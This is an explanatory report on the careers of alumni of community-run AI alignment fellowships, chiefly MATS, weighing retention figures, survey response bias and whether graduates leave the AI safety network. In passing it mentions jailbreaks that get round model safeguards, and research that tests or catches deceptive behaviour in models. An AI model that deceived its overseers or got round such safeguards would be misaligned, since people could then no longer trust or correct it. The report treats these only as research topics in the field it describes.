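# Where graduates of community-run AI alignment training programs go to work

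## What are community-run alignment training programs, and what counts as isolation?

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent severe harm from such systems. Since 2021, several nonprofits have trained newcomers in both through fellowships, in which each newcomer works on a project for a few weeks or months under an experienced researcher. These nonprofits grew out of the AI safety community, a network of people and organizations that work on severe risks from AI and share funders, online forums and offices. Their programs are community-run in the sense that no university, company or government operates them.

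The largest community-run alignment training program is MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that has had more than 600 participants. Its alumni work at AI companies, in government, at universities and at small research nonprofits, several of which other alumni founded. Whether they have moved beyond the program's network or mostly moved around within it depends a good deal on how one classifies their employers.

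### How MATS works

MATS began as a trial in the autumn of 2021. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) asked the teachers of an introductory AI safety course to name promising participants, interviewed them, and paid them to spend ten hours a week for six weeks reading and rewriting earlier alignment research. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, was the only mentor. He chose the reading and decided who went on to a two-month research phase. When SERI announced the trial that December, it described its long-term goal as a "self-sustaining community of alignment theorist mentees and mentors", which would connect newcomers to problems and, it hoped, to research organizations. The announcement did not mention universities, companies or governments as destinations. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, saw the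 program similarly. Its grant notice for the second cohort, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, lists connecting scholars "with the Berkeley alignment research community" among the program's aims.

MATS first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, according to the program's *Frequently asked questions*. The organization is an independent nonprofit with no formal tie to the University of California, Berkeley.

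MATS has grown quickly. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*), and the next had 58 fellows and 17 mentors (MATS, *Winter 2023*). By summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the summer 2026 cohort, its largest, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, from one mentor for every four or five fellows to nearly one per fellow. In 2026 MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three, the latest of which finished on December 4.

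MATS counted a total of 446 fellows at the end of 2025 and reported 527 alumni in May 2026. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, from autumn 2026, gives a figure of 631, which covers everyone who has taken part and so probably includes people who had not yet finished. A placement rate depends on which of these groups is used as the denominator.

Applicants to the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 go through three stages. They first submit their background, short written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and choose among seven tracks that range from laboratory-style experiments on language models to policy, biosecurity and founding new organizations. Those who advance then apply to "streams", which are research agendas with one or more mentors each. Applicants to the experimental track must first pass tests of coding and research judgment. In the last stage,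 mentors interview applicants, sometimes set them work tests, and rank them. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching procedure combines both sets of rankings into a single offer per person. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers in the summer 2026 selection, or about one offer for every 18 applicants.

The main phase lasts ten to twelve weeks. Fellows work full time on a research project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager on MATS's staff helps them plan and gets stalled projects moving. They write a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. Fellows in the summer 2026 cohort received $15,000 for twelve weeks, and those who start in January 2027 will receive $19,200. MATS also provides housing, meals, travel and, on the technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. Fellows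 share an office and meals, most share housing, and the staff organize parties, hikes and game nights every week. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) lists "a social network in the AI safety community" among the things a fellow gains.

After the main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Their mentor has to endorse them, and blinded reviewers assess their work from the first twelve weeks. About three quarters of fellows continue, and MATS estimates that the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time people spend in the program. This complicates any count of where alumni work. Someone who finished the main phase in August may still be receiving a MATS stipend the following summer, and a survey taken in between would count them as working on AI safety even without an outside employer. The training program is itself the employer in the newer MATS Residency,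 which, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), pays up to 30 researchers a year between $155,000 and $285,000 to follow their own agendas for six months to two years.

### Related programs

Several other fellowships resemble MATS in format but lean towards policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, brings fellows to London for three months to study a question of their choice under a supervisor and pays them £12,000, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. It also runs a program in Washington, which its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes as bipartisan. ERA hosts fellows in Cambridge, England, for ten weeks of technical research, governance research, or a combination of the two, such as ways for a regulator to verify what a data center is running. Pivotal had 129 alumni after seven cohorts of its nine-week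 fellowship in London, and the round that opens in January 2027 will last more than 15 weeks, according to tobias h's announcement for Pivotal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a smaller fellowship in policy research.

Talos prepares people for careers in European AI policy, and Tarbell trains journalists to cover AI. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, notes that these two prioritize placing people in jobs, whereas MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and IAPS focus mainly on research. Talos is therefore designed to produce a high placement rate, and it would be a mistake to judge a research fellowship by the same figure without mentioning this difference in purpose.

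Other programs tend to come earlier in a career. SPAR matches part-time participants with mentors who supervise them remotely. AI Safety Camp forms teams, mostly online, around people who propose projects. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers the programming and mathematics of alignment research. Many MATS fellows have taken part in at least one of these three programs.

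Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also run fellowships. Anthropic reports that one of its fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing a handful of examples, and that this work became a key part of the safeguards on its deployed models. The company picks and pays its fellows and can use their results directly in its products, whereas a community-run program has to find someone else to use what its fellows discover.

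The programs are not fully separate from the AI labs, though. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes an "Anthropic Stream", which opens with mentors pitching projects for fellows to choose from. MATS says that people from this stream often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley. A fellow can thus spend ten weeks working on an Anthropic researcher's idea under that researcher's supervision, while a nonprofit pays the stipend.

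### Who the community is, and why it matters whether alumni leave

The AI safety community has no membership list. Many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, or through the rationalist movement, which formed around online writing on how to reason well and took an early interest in AI risk. They publish on the same forums, chiefly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, and work from a few shared offices in Berkeley and London. Much of their funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

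In an older post, ERA said that Open Philanthropy funded it, that Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, hosted it legally and administratively, and that its mentors came from various organizations concerned with existential risk. A fellow who went from ERA to one of those organizations would have changed employers without leaving the network.

Whether alumni leave matters because research on AI risk is only useful if it reaches people who can act on it. A technique for catching deceptive behavior in a model protects nobody until the engineers who train and deploy models adopt it. Papers convey some of that knowledge, but people take much of it with them when they change jobs. Companies and governments also decide which models to release and under what rules, and a researcher at a small nonprofit can do little more than try to persuade them.

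A person whose salary, housing and friendships all depend on a small circle has reasons not to criticize its beliefs, and people who learned a subject from the same teacher may miss the same mistakes. For example, four of the alumni featured on the MATS home page had Evan Hubinger as a mentor: Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organization Timaeus; and Johannes Treutlein and Nina Panickssery, who work at Anthropic. This doesn't prove groupthink, and a good mentor will produce successful students in any field, but these four people offer fewer independent points of view than their three separate employers might suggest.

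Close ties among alumni can be useful. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust one another and the program let them watch each other work before committing to anything. An alumnus who leaves the network may also leave the field, for example to write advertising software, which does nothing for AI safety. Alumni who keep in touch, or even hire each other, are therefore not necessarily isolated. They are isolated as a group if most of those who stay in the field work for employers inside the network and their findings and objections seldom reach people outside it.

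### Two measures and three jobs

The usual way to sort alumni is by sector, the kind of institution that employs them. The sectors are universities, frontier labs, government bodies and nonprofits, plus a category for independent researchers, who have no employer and typically live on a personal grant. These categories are fairly easy to apply, although companies that alumni set up to sell safety tools fit none of them well.

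Whether an employer is linked to the community is separate from which sector it belongs to. An employer is community-linked if its founders or main funders come from the AI safety community. For an independent researcher, it makes sense to look at the grantmaker. Community link takes more judgment to determine than sector because founders leave, funders change, and a large organization may have one team full of community members while most of its staff have no ties to the community.

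Published placement figures usually combine jobs inside and outside the network. In 2025 MATS reported that more than 200 alumni were working on AI safety or security at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more". The total covers three frontier labs, a British government institute, a long-established American think tank and several organizations that came out of the community, including one founded by an alumnus. The longer list of employers on the MATS home page even includes Coefficient Giving. The total doesn't show how many alumni had left the network.

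Three kinds of job show how the measures come apart.

| Job | Sector | Community-linked employer? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a nonprofit that alumni founded, such as Timaeus | Nonprofit | Yes |
| Member of a safety team at a frontier lab | Frontier lab | Depends on the lab, and on whether one looks at the company or the team |
| PhD student whose supervisor has no tie to the community | University | No |

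A job at a nonprofit is the simple case of isolation. The graduate has a new employer, a new title and perhaps a new research agenda, but the nonprofit's founders went through the same program and its money probably comes from the same few donors.

The lab job is the most disputed case. Judged by sector, it is clearly integration, because the alumnus works at a company that builds frontier models and can influence how they are trained and tested. Judged by community ties, the answer depends on the company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is not a community-linked company. Anthropic is harder to classify, because several of its founders and some of its earliest investors had ties to the community, while most of its later capital has come from large technology companies and conventional funds. Treutlein joined a company where his former mentor also works. Even at Google DeepMind,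 an alumnus may already know some colleagues, since Neel Nanda, who does interpretability research there (the study of what goes on inside a model), has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Someone who cares most about influence on decisions will count these jobs as a success for the programs, but someone who worries about independent criticism has less reason to, because the alumnus may have the same colleagues as before and now works for a company whose products they would need to criticize.

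A PhD with an unconnected supervisor counts as integration on both measures, but the university's name is not enough to identify one. Pivotal says that some of its alumni have begun doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL in Lausanne and Max Planck, and whether those students have left the network depends on who supervises and funds them. Treutlein started a doctorate after MATS at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, a university group that Open Philanthropy helped to launch. A count by sector would have classed him as an academic then and as a lab employee from 2024, when he moved to Anthropic. Alumni can also leave the network later. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a former fellow who became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft, so surveys a few years apart would have recorded first a community-linked employer and then an outside one.

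## What share of alumni still work on AI safety, and how reliable are the figures?

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety, and a separate count of people from nine fellowships gave the same figure. Both are retention rates, meaning the share of a program's alumni who work on AI safety at some later date, in any sector. Most alumni probably stay in the field, but their share is uncertain because the counts with a known method covered at most half of the alumni, and it is often unclear which jobs qualify as AI safety work.

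### How many alumni stay in the field

The most detailed account of MATS alumni's careers comes from a survey MATS ran in the first half of 2024. It covered the first four programs, held between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% (35 people) said they were working or interning on alignment or on control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Another 29% (21 people) said they were doing independent alignment research. MATS combined the two groups in its main result, that 78% of respondents (56 people) were working in alignment.

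More than a third of those 56 were independent researchers with no employer. Without them, the share in alignment drops from 78% to 49%. Some people choose to work independently, and one respondent had a list of about ten projects to pursue alone. Others do independent research to stay in the field while they look for a job. Another respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Among all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would help them at this stage of their careers.

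Of the MATS respondents, 54% (39 people) had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If that proportion held for all 39, about 25 found a job this way, fewer than the 35 who said they were working or interning on alignment. The others may include one respondent who had gone back to a doctorate at Imperial College London with an idea from MATS and another who was co-founding an AI safety company.

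MATS has quoted a figure of 80% since autumn 2025, though not always for the same group. When it invited applications for its ninth program, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. A few months later, in its call for summer 2026, it said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in the field, with no graduation cutoff. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who has led MATS's strategy since 2022, said that 80% of all 446 fellows to date had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and that about 98% had work of some kind. By those figures, roughly 18% of former fellows work in other fields. Kidd added that some of the 80% were independent researchers on grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund.

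Kidd's version is hard to take literally. The 446 fellows seem to include the 98 from summer 2025, and MATS announced that autumn that 75 of those 98 were continuing in its six-month extension. Most of the 75 would still have been in the extension in January. If 80% of the 446 had permanent jobs, that would be 357 people, or 96% of everyone outside the extension. Kidd more likely applied the rate for earlier alumni to the whole group.

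Neither announcement explains how MATS arrived at 80%. In reply to a reader of the 2024 survey report, MATS wrote that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public. The 80% may come from that research, which would make it more trustworthy than the survey because MATS could look up alumni who had not answered it. Outsiders still cannot check the figure without knowing how many alumni MATS traced and how it treated those it could not find.

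The count covering nine fellowships began as a research project in the summer of 2025. Its compiler went through 647 people's LinkedIn profiles, about a third of them from MATS. They estimated that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, and found it encouraging that this matched MATS's own figure.

The compiler also advised readers to treat the 80% as a rough indication. AI tools had extracted some of the data, and the compiler had then judged, person by person, whether each job was in AI safety. The compiler said they had no formal definition of the term and had been "eyeballing it". They agreed with a reader that it would be surprising if every fellowship kept as many people in the field as MATS does. The profiles also include people who were still fellows at the time. If the 80% includes them, it is too high for alumni.

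Both versions of the 80% figure also mix people who have had years to leave the field with people who have only just finished. Roughly two thirds of the 446 MATS fellows took part after the summer of 2023. A high rate in such a recent group is weak evidence of how many will still be in the field in five years. The compiler of the LinkedIn dataset listed retention after one, two and three years among the questions that researchers could still study using the profiles.

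### Alumni missing from the counts

A survey has response bias when the people who answer it differ from those who do not, which could easily happen with program alumni. Someone who has left AI safety for an ordinary software job has little reason to fill in a form about alignment research, while someone who got their job through the program may be glad to. The bias could also run the other way, since a busy researcher at a frontier lab may ignore the form.

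Nobody can tell from the replies how large the bias is, but it is possible to calculate the most it could be. If *r* is the share of alumni who responded, *p* the share of respondents in the field and *q* the share of non-respondents in the field, then

true retention rate = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

In the 2024 survey, 72 alumni responded, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) worked in alignment. The share among the other 85 alumni is unknown. If none of them worked in alignment, the true rate was 36% (56 of 157), and if all of them did, it was 90% (141 of 157). The gap between these bounds is 54 percentage points, equal to the share of alumni who did not respond. Sampling error is small by comparison. If the 72 had been a random sample of the 157, the margin of error would have been about seven points in either direction.

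Neither bound is believable. It would be strange if every alumnus who skipped the survey had left the field, and just as strange if every one of them had stayed. Intermediate cases are more useful:

| Share of non-respondents in alignment | Retention rate for all alumni of the first four programs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 26% (a third of the respondents' rate) | 50% |
| 39% (half of the respondents' rate) | 57% |
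| 78% (same as the respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The overall rate would fall below half only if non-respondents were less than a third as likely as respondents to work in alignment. That is possible, but it would be a very large difference between people who passed the same selection and went through the same program. Most of these alumni were therefore probably still in the field in 2024, though the share may well have been closer to 60% than to 78%.

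The LinkedIn dataset has a similar gap because it covers only people who mention their fellowship on their profile. The compiler estimated that these people make up between a third and a half of all alumni. If the dataset covers half of alumni and 80% of those work in the field, the true rate could be from 40% to 90%. If it covers a third, the rate could be from 27% to 93%.

LinkedIn data and surveys miss somewhat different people. A reader who noticed that the dataset had 218 MATS profiles, against the 446 fellows MATS reported, suggested two explanations. People who have left AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profile because it means little to their new employers, and senior people in the field may remove it to avoid unsolicited messages. The reader thought the first was more likely, in which case 80% is an overestimate. But the dataset should include some people who would never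 return a survey, because it uses public profiles.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, with every program from the first to the eighth represented. If MATS sent the survey to all 446 people who had taken part by then, 28% responded. In that case, even if every respondent still worked on AI safety, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. The analysis warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound.

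### What counts as working on AI safety

Even a complete survey would need a rule for deciding which jobs count as AI safety work. In 2024 the alumni chose the categories for their own jobs. Members of safety teams at frontier labs generally chose alignment and control, but some also chose capabilities, which covers work to make models more powerful. MATS quoted one person in the capabilities category whose description of their job began with "Alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and a specialist in it could be making models safer, more capable, or both.

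The category for alignment and control was also narrow. One respondent planned to continue working on AI policy in the US government, which most people in the field would call AI safety work but which is not obviously alignment or control, so this person may have been outside the 78%. MATS later reported that 80% were working on AI safety or security, a broader category that would include a policy official or someone who protects a lab's models from theft. Because the two percentages cover different sets of jobs and different alumni, their closeness may be a coincidence and doesn't show that the rate was stable.

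The 2025 survey shows how unclear categories can make a count badly wrong. *Where do MATS alumni go?* tabulates outcomes for the 106 of 123 respondents who took part in the fourth program or later. Two columns give the share of each cohort at an "AI safety org" and at a "frontier lab". The fourth program took place in summer 2023 and the eighth in summer 2025, and the labels ending in .1 probably refer to the extension that followed each main phase.

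| Cohort | Respondents | At an "AI safety org" | At a "frontier lab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

The percentages put 101 of the 106 respondents at an AI safety organization and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people must be in both columns. Some overlap makes sense, because a person on Anthropic's alignment team could reasonably tick both boxes. But the table also puts four out of five respondents at a frontier lab, including 31 of the 33 from the eighth program, the most recent cohort. That cannot be right for this cohort. The program ran during the summer of 2025, so its fellows were finishing the main phase, or had only just finished it, when the survey went out,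 and most then stayed on for the extension.

The table evidently contains an error. Respondents may have misread the question, perhaps by naming the lab where their mentor worked, or other answers may have been miscoded as "yes" during the analysis. Blank answers probably aren't the cause, because the author counted them as "no", which would have lowered the percentages. The written summary also conflicts with the table, since it puts the share at AI safety organizations at "50–80%+", while every cohort in the table is at 83% or higher.

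The table comes from an unsigned review, dated May 10, 2026, of how MATS selects its fellows. The review's 31 analyses draw on applications, mentors' evaluations and the alumni survey, and it ends with recommendations for the next selection round, so its author probably worked for MATS or with its permission. References to notes "saved to project memory" and to automated tests suggest that an AI coding agent did part of the work. The survey answers behind the table are probably genuine, but it is unclear whether anyone at MATS checked the percentages against what it knew about its fellows. The two employer columns can't be used to estimate how many alumni stay in the field or how many join frontier labs.

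### Figures from other programs

Other programs publish less information. ERA has had more than 200 fellows and publishes the names and employers of 27 of them, but gives no retention rate. It chose the 27 because they work on risks from advanced AI, so the list cannot show how common that outcome is. The entries also don't all date from the same time. One places a former fellow at GovAI who, according to the same page, now works at Microsoft.

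The reported share is much lower for BlueDot Impact, which runs an introductory course. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page about efforts to expand AI safety research, puts the share who work full-time in the field at 37%, citing an analysis of BlueDot's 2022 cohort. The figure is secondhand and deserves little weight. A lower share than MATS's would be expected even if BlueDot's teaching were just as good, because many people take an introductory course to find out whether the subject interests them, whereas MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants.

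| Count | Date | People covered | What counted as staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey | First half of 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | Respondent chose alignment or control work, or independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS announcement | Autumn 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security | 80% |
| LinkedIn dataset of nine fellowships | Summer 2025 | 647 people, perhaps a third to a half of the total | Compiler's judgment of each job | About 80% |
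| Survey table in *Where do MATS alumni go?* | Third quarter of 2025 | 106 of 123 respondents | Employer coded as an "AI safety org" | 83–100%, depending on the cohort |
| BlueDot figure in *Field Building Analysis* | 2022 cohort | Participants in an introductory course | Full-time work in AI safety | 37% |
| ERA alumni list | No single date | 27 of more than 200 fellows, chosen by ERA | Work on risks from advanced AI | No rate |

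### Why retention is a poor measure of isolation

A retention rate doesn't measure how widely a program's alumni have spread beyond the community. Two programs with 100 alumni each could both have 80 still working on AI safety, a retention rate of 80%. The first program's 80 might all work at nonprofits that former fellows founded with money from Coefficient Giving, while the second's work at government institutes, at Google DeepMind, and in university departments whose professors have no ties to the community.

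Of the 27 people on ERA's alumni list, four are at the British and American governments' AI institutes, four are listed under GovAI, which runs its own fellowships, and one works at Coefficient Giving. A retention rate counts all these jobs equally. It also counts people who are in another fellowship, which 11% of those in the LinkedIn dataset went on to.

Some of the alumni who lower the retention rate may have the most contact with people outside the AI safety community. One respondent to the 2024 survey was a postdoctoral researcher on topics unrelated to alignment who still thought about alignment in their spare time. By job title this person has left the field, but they work with academics who may never have met anyone from the AI safety community, and could interest some of them in the subject. If a program persuaded this researcher to join an alumni-founded nonprofit, its retention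 rate would rise, but it would lose that connection.

The compiler of the LinkedIn dataset found that most alumni still in AI safety worked at nonprofits. Many nonprofits in the field have founders or funders from the community, so this is some evidence of isolation, with alumni staying close to where they started. The evidence is weak because it rests on the same quick judgments as the 80% figure, and because nonprofits include organizations as different as Timaeus and RAND.

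## How many alumni go on to more fellowships, independent research or organizations founded by alumni?

In the LinkedIn dataset of nine programs, 11% of people did another fellowship afterwards. In MATS's 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were doing independent research, and MATS says that about 10% of its earlier alumni co-founded an AI safety organization. These figures can't be added together because they come from different counts and the groups overlap. All three routes usually keep people inside the community, because much of the money for fellowships, personal grants and new organizations comes from the same few funders.

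### Repeat fellowships

The dataset's compiler looked for other AI safety fellowships on each of the 647 profiles and found at least one on 139 (21.5%). Eighty people had done another fellowship before the one that put them in the dataset, and 72 had done one after it, so at least 13 had done others both before and after.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
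|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

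Apart's fellowship grew out of short research competitions, and PIBBSS recruits researchers from other sciences, such as biology. The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, probably because some people took part in two of the nine programs.

MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it. The reverse was true for ERA, which surprised the compiler, who considered it about as competitive as most of the other programs. A reader who had applied to the programs was less surprised, and thought MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge of the field than ERA, Pivotal or Talos did.

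The compiler also counted moves between programs, in either direction. The most common were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. Nine people had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and nine between GovAI and IAPS. Seven had moved between MATS and ARENA, and seven between GovAI and Talos. GovAI has as many links as MATS but only about half as many profiles, so the policy programs are more tightly connected than the technical ones.

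The compiler thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of people did a second fellowship at this level. Places are scarce, and someone who does a second fellowship takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer. Many rejected applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Another reader of the dataset saw no waste, and compared a fellowship to a career-change grant that comes with a mentor. Some people need three months to change careers, others need six, and some never do.

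The direction of the moves supports the second view, that people progress through fellowships rather than circulate among them. People mostly do SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA before MATS. ERA fellows did twice as many fellowships after ERA as before it, so most of the 13 people who did both ERA and GovAI probably did ERA first. But the case for this view depends on what people did after their last fellowship, which these counts leave out.

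MATS's low figure is also misleading. Most of its fellows go straight into the extension, which is longer than a whole fellowship at ERA or Pivotal but doesn't count as a second one on LinkedIn. Counting the extension separately would give MATS by far the highest repeat rate of the nine programs. Some people have also done MATS twice, including Thomas Larsen, who took part in summer 2022 and again the following winter with a different mentor. For all nine programs, the share who eventually do another fellowship is probably higher than the table shows, because some people in the dataset were still in their first one.

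### What happened after the spring 2024 extension

MATS has followed one group of fellows closely after they left. Its extension from April to July 2024 accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Unlike later fellows, those accepted had to raise their own money, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement. About 45% of them worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by several safety organizations. Another 11% worked in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely, many because of visas.

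About five months after the extension, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36. Six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were doing a PhD, and three (17%) had no job. One was building skills in industry outside AI safety, and one had co-founded a research organization, Decode Research.

The report gives two figures for jobs at existing organizations. Its summary lists 6% (one person) at technical safety organizations, while a later passage lists about 17% (three people) at established organizations. Both may be correct if the second figure includes other kinds of employer, such as the frontier lab that one alumnus joined in a technical role unrelated to safety. The categories add up to 18 only if this one counts three people.

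This group did well on retention, the usual measure. Eleven of the 18 (61%) worked full-time on AI safety and another four did some related work, for a rate of 83%. But at most three had a job at an established organization. Most of the others who had stayed in the field were living on grants or studying for a doctorate.

Near the end of the MATS extension, 16 fellows answered a survey about their plans, and almost all wanted to join an existing safety organization or a frontier lab as their first or second choice. More than 60% worried about their technical experience, since top labs often ask for three to five years of engineering. At least one wondered whether doing MATS again was the best realistic option. MATS later found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did, although several had tried. Two people had entered or continued a PhD as planned, and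 one had got a job at a safety organization.

The lack of lab jobs doesn't show much, because MATS could compare plans with outcomes for at most 16 people, most of them from the London office, and five months is a short time to get hired. MATS alumni have since joined frontier labs. With only 18 respondents, each person also accounts for almost six percentage points, and alumni who were doing badly may have been less willing to talk.

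The 17% without work is probably not typical of alumni, since Ryan Kidd estimated about 2% for all former fellows. Both figures can be right, because Kidd's estimate included people who had left MATS up to four years earlier and some still on its stipend. The follow-up came at a particularly difficult time, when one source of money had ended and the next had not begun. MATS called the three cases a partial failure in how it prepared fellows to leave, and proposed more career coaching and backup plans.

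### Independent research and who pays for it

Independent researchers typically send a proposal to a grantmaker and, if it succeeds, receive enough to live on for some months. When the money runs out, they apply again. The Long-Term Future Fund was one of the main sources of such grants. According to EA Funds, the group it belonged to, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little over $40,000, though not all grants went to individuals.

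In the 2024 survey by MATS, one alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and relied on friends from the program to make it bearable. Fellows in the spring 2024 extension often had to pay for computing out of their grants, and most of those considering independent research doubted that it would be stable. Foreign researchers also face time limits. MATS notes that they can get a visa to work independently in London for up to six months, while the United States typically limits visitors to three.

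The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing. One of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers now offered career-transition grants on a large scale and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals had also created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund.

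Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, still accepts applications from individuals. It started with about $1 million and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. A second channel, Lightcone Commons, expected to give away $15–25 million in its first round, from funders including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, technology billionaires who have long supported AI safety. So there is probably no less money for independent researchers than before. Nearly all of it still comes from within the community, however, and one reader of the closure announcement pointed out that in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

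It's hard to say whether independent research has become less common since the 2024 survey. The website of MATS said in autumn 2026 that 75% of alumni worked in the field, but it did not separate employees from people on grants. The best available clue is in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which gives the share of respondents in each cohort who had received funding after the program. The percentages imply these numbers:

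| MATS program | Respondents | Had received funding after MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth and fifth (summer 2023 to spring 2024) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Sixth | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| Seventh | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 33 | 7 (21%) |

This column looks more believable than the employer columns in the same analysis, which contain an obvious error. For example, all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension reported funding, and nobody could join that extension without it.

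The fall from 90% to 21% is consistent with fewer alumni living on grants. Part of it must come from timing, because people from the eighth program had hardly had a chance to apply for anything when they answered. MATS also now pays for the extension, so a fellow who needed a personal grant in 2024 would today receive a MATS stipend for the same work with the same mentor. The share of alumni doing independent research has probably fallen, but some of the change is in who pays them, which is weak evidence about how soon they find an employer.

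### Alumni who found organizations

MATS has described its founders in slightly different ways. In its 2025 call for applications to its ninth program, MATS said that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active. A few months later, it gave a figure of around 10% for alumni in general. In a fundraising post, Kidd said that 10% of the pre-2025 group had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", which could include people who started teams inside existing companies.

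These versions imply different numbers of people. Fewer than 350 fellows had finished before 2025, so 10% of them would be at most 35 founders, while 10% of all 446 fellows through the end of 2025 would be about 45. There must be fewer organizations than founders, since fellows often start one together. Counting only founders whose start-ups are still active also leaves out people whose organizations closed.

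Even so, founders matter more to the question of isolation than their number suggests, because each successful one creates jobs that later alumni can fill. MATS says its purpose includes helping people found new organizations, as well as join existing ones or do independent research. In autumn 2026 it opened a separate track for people who want to start organizations or training programs. Funders are encouraging new organizations too. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of fellowships and courses but too few organizations that can hire the people who complete them.

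Some founders have since moved to other parts of the network. After MATS, Larsen worked at MIRI and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Larsen later became a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. Many other alumni depend on funders of this kind.

### Apollo Research

Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, and Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, both took part in MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. They started their organizations within months of each other in 2023.

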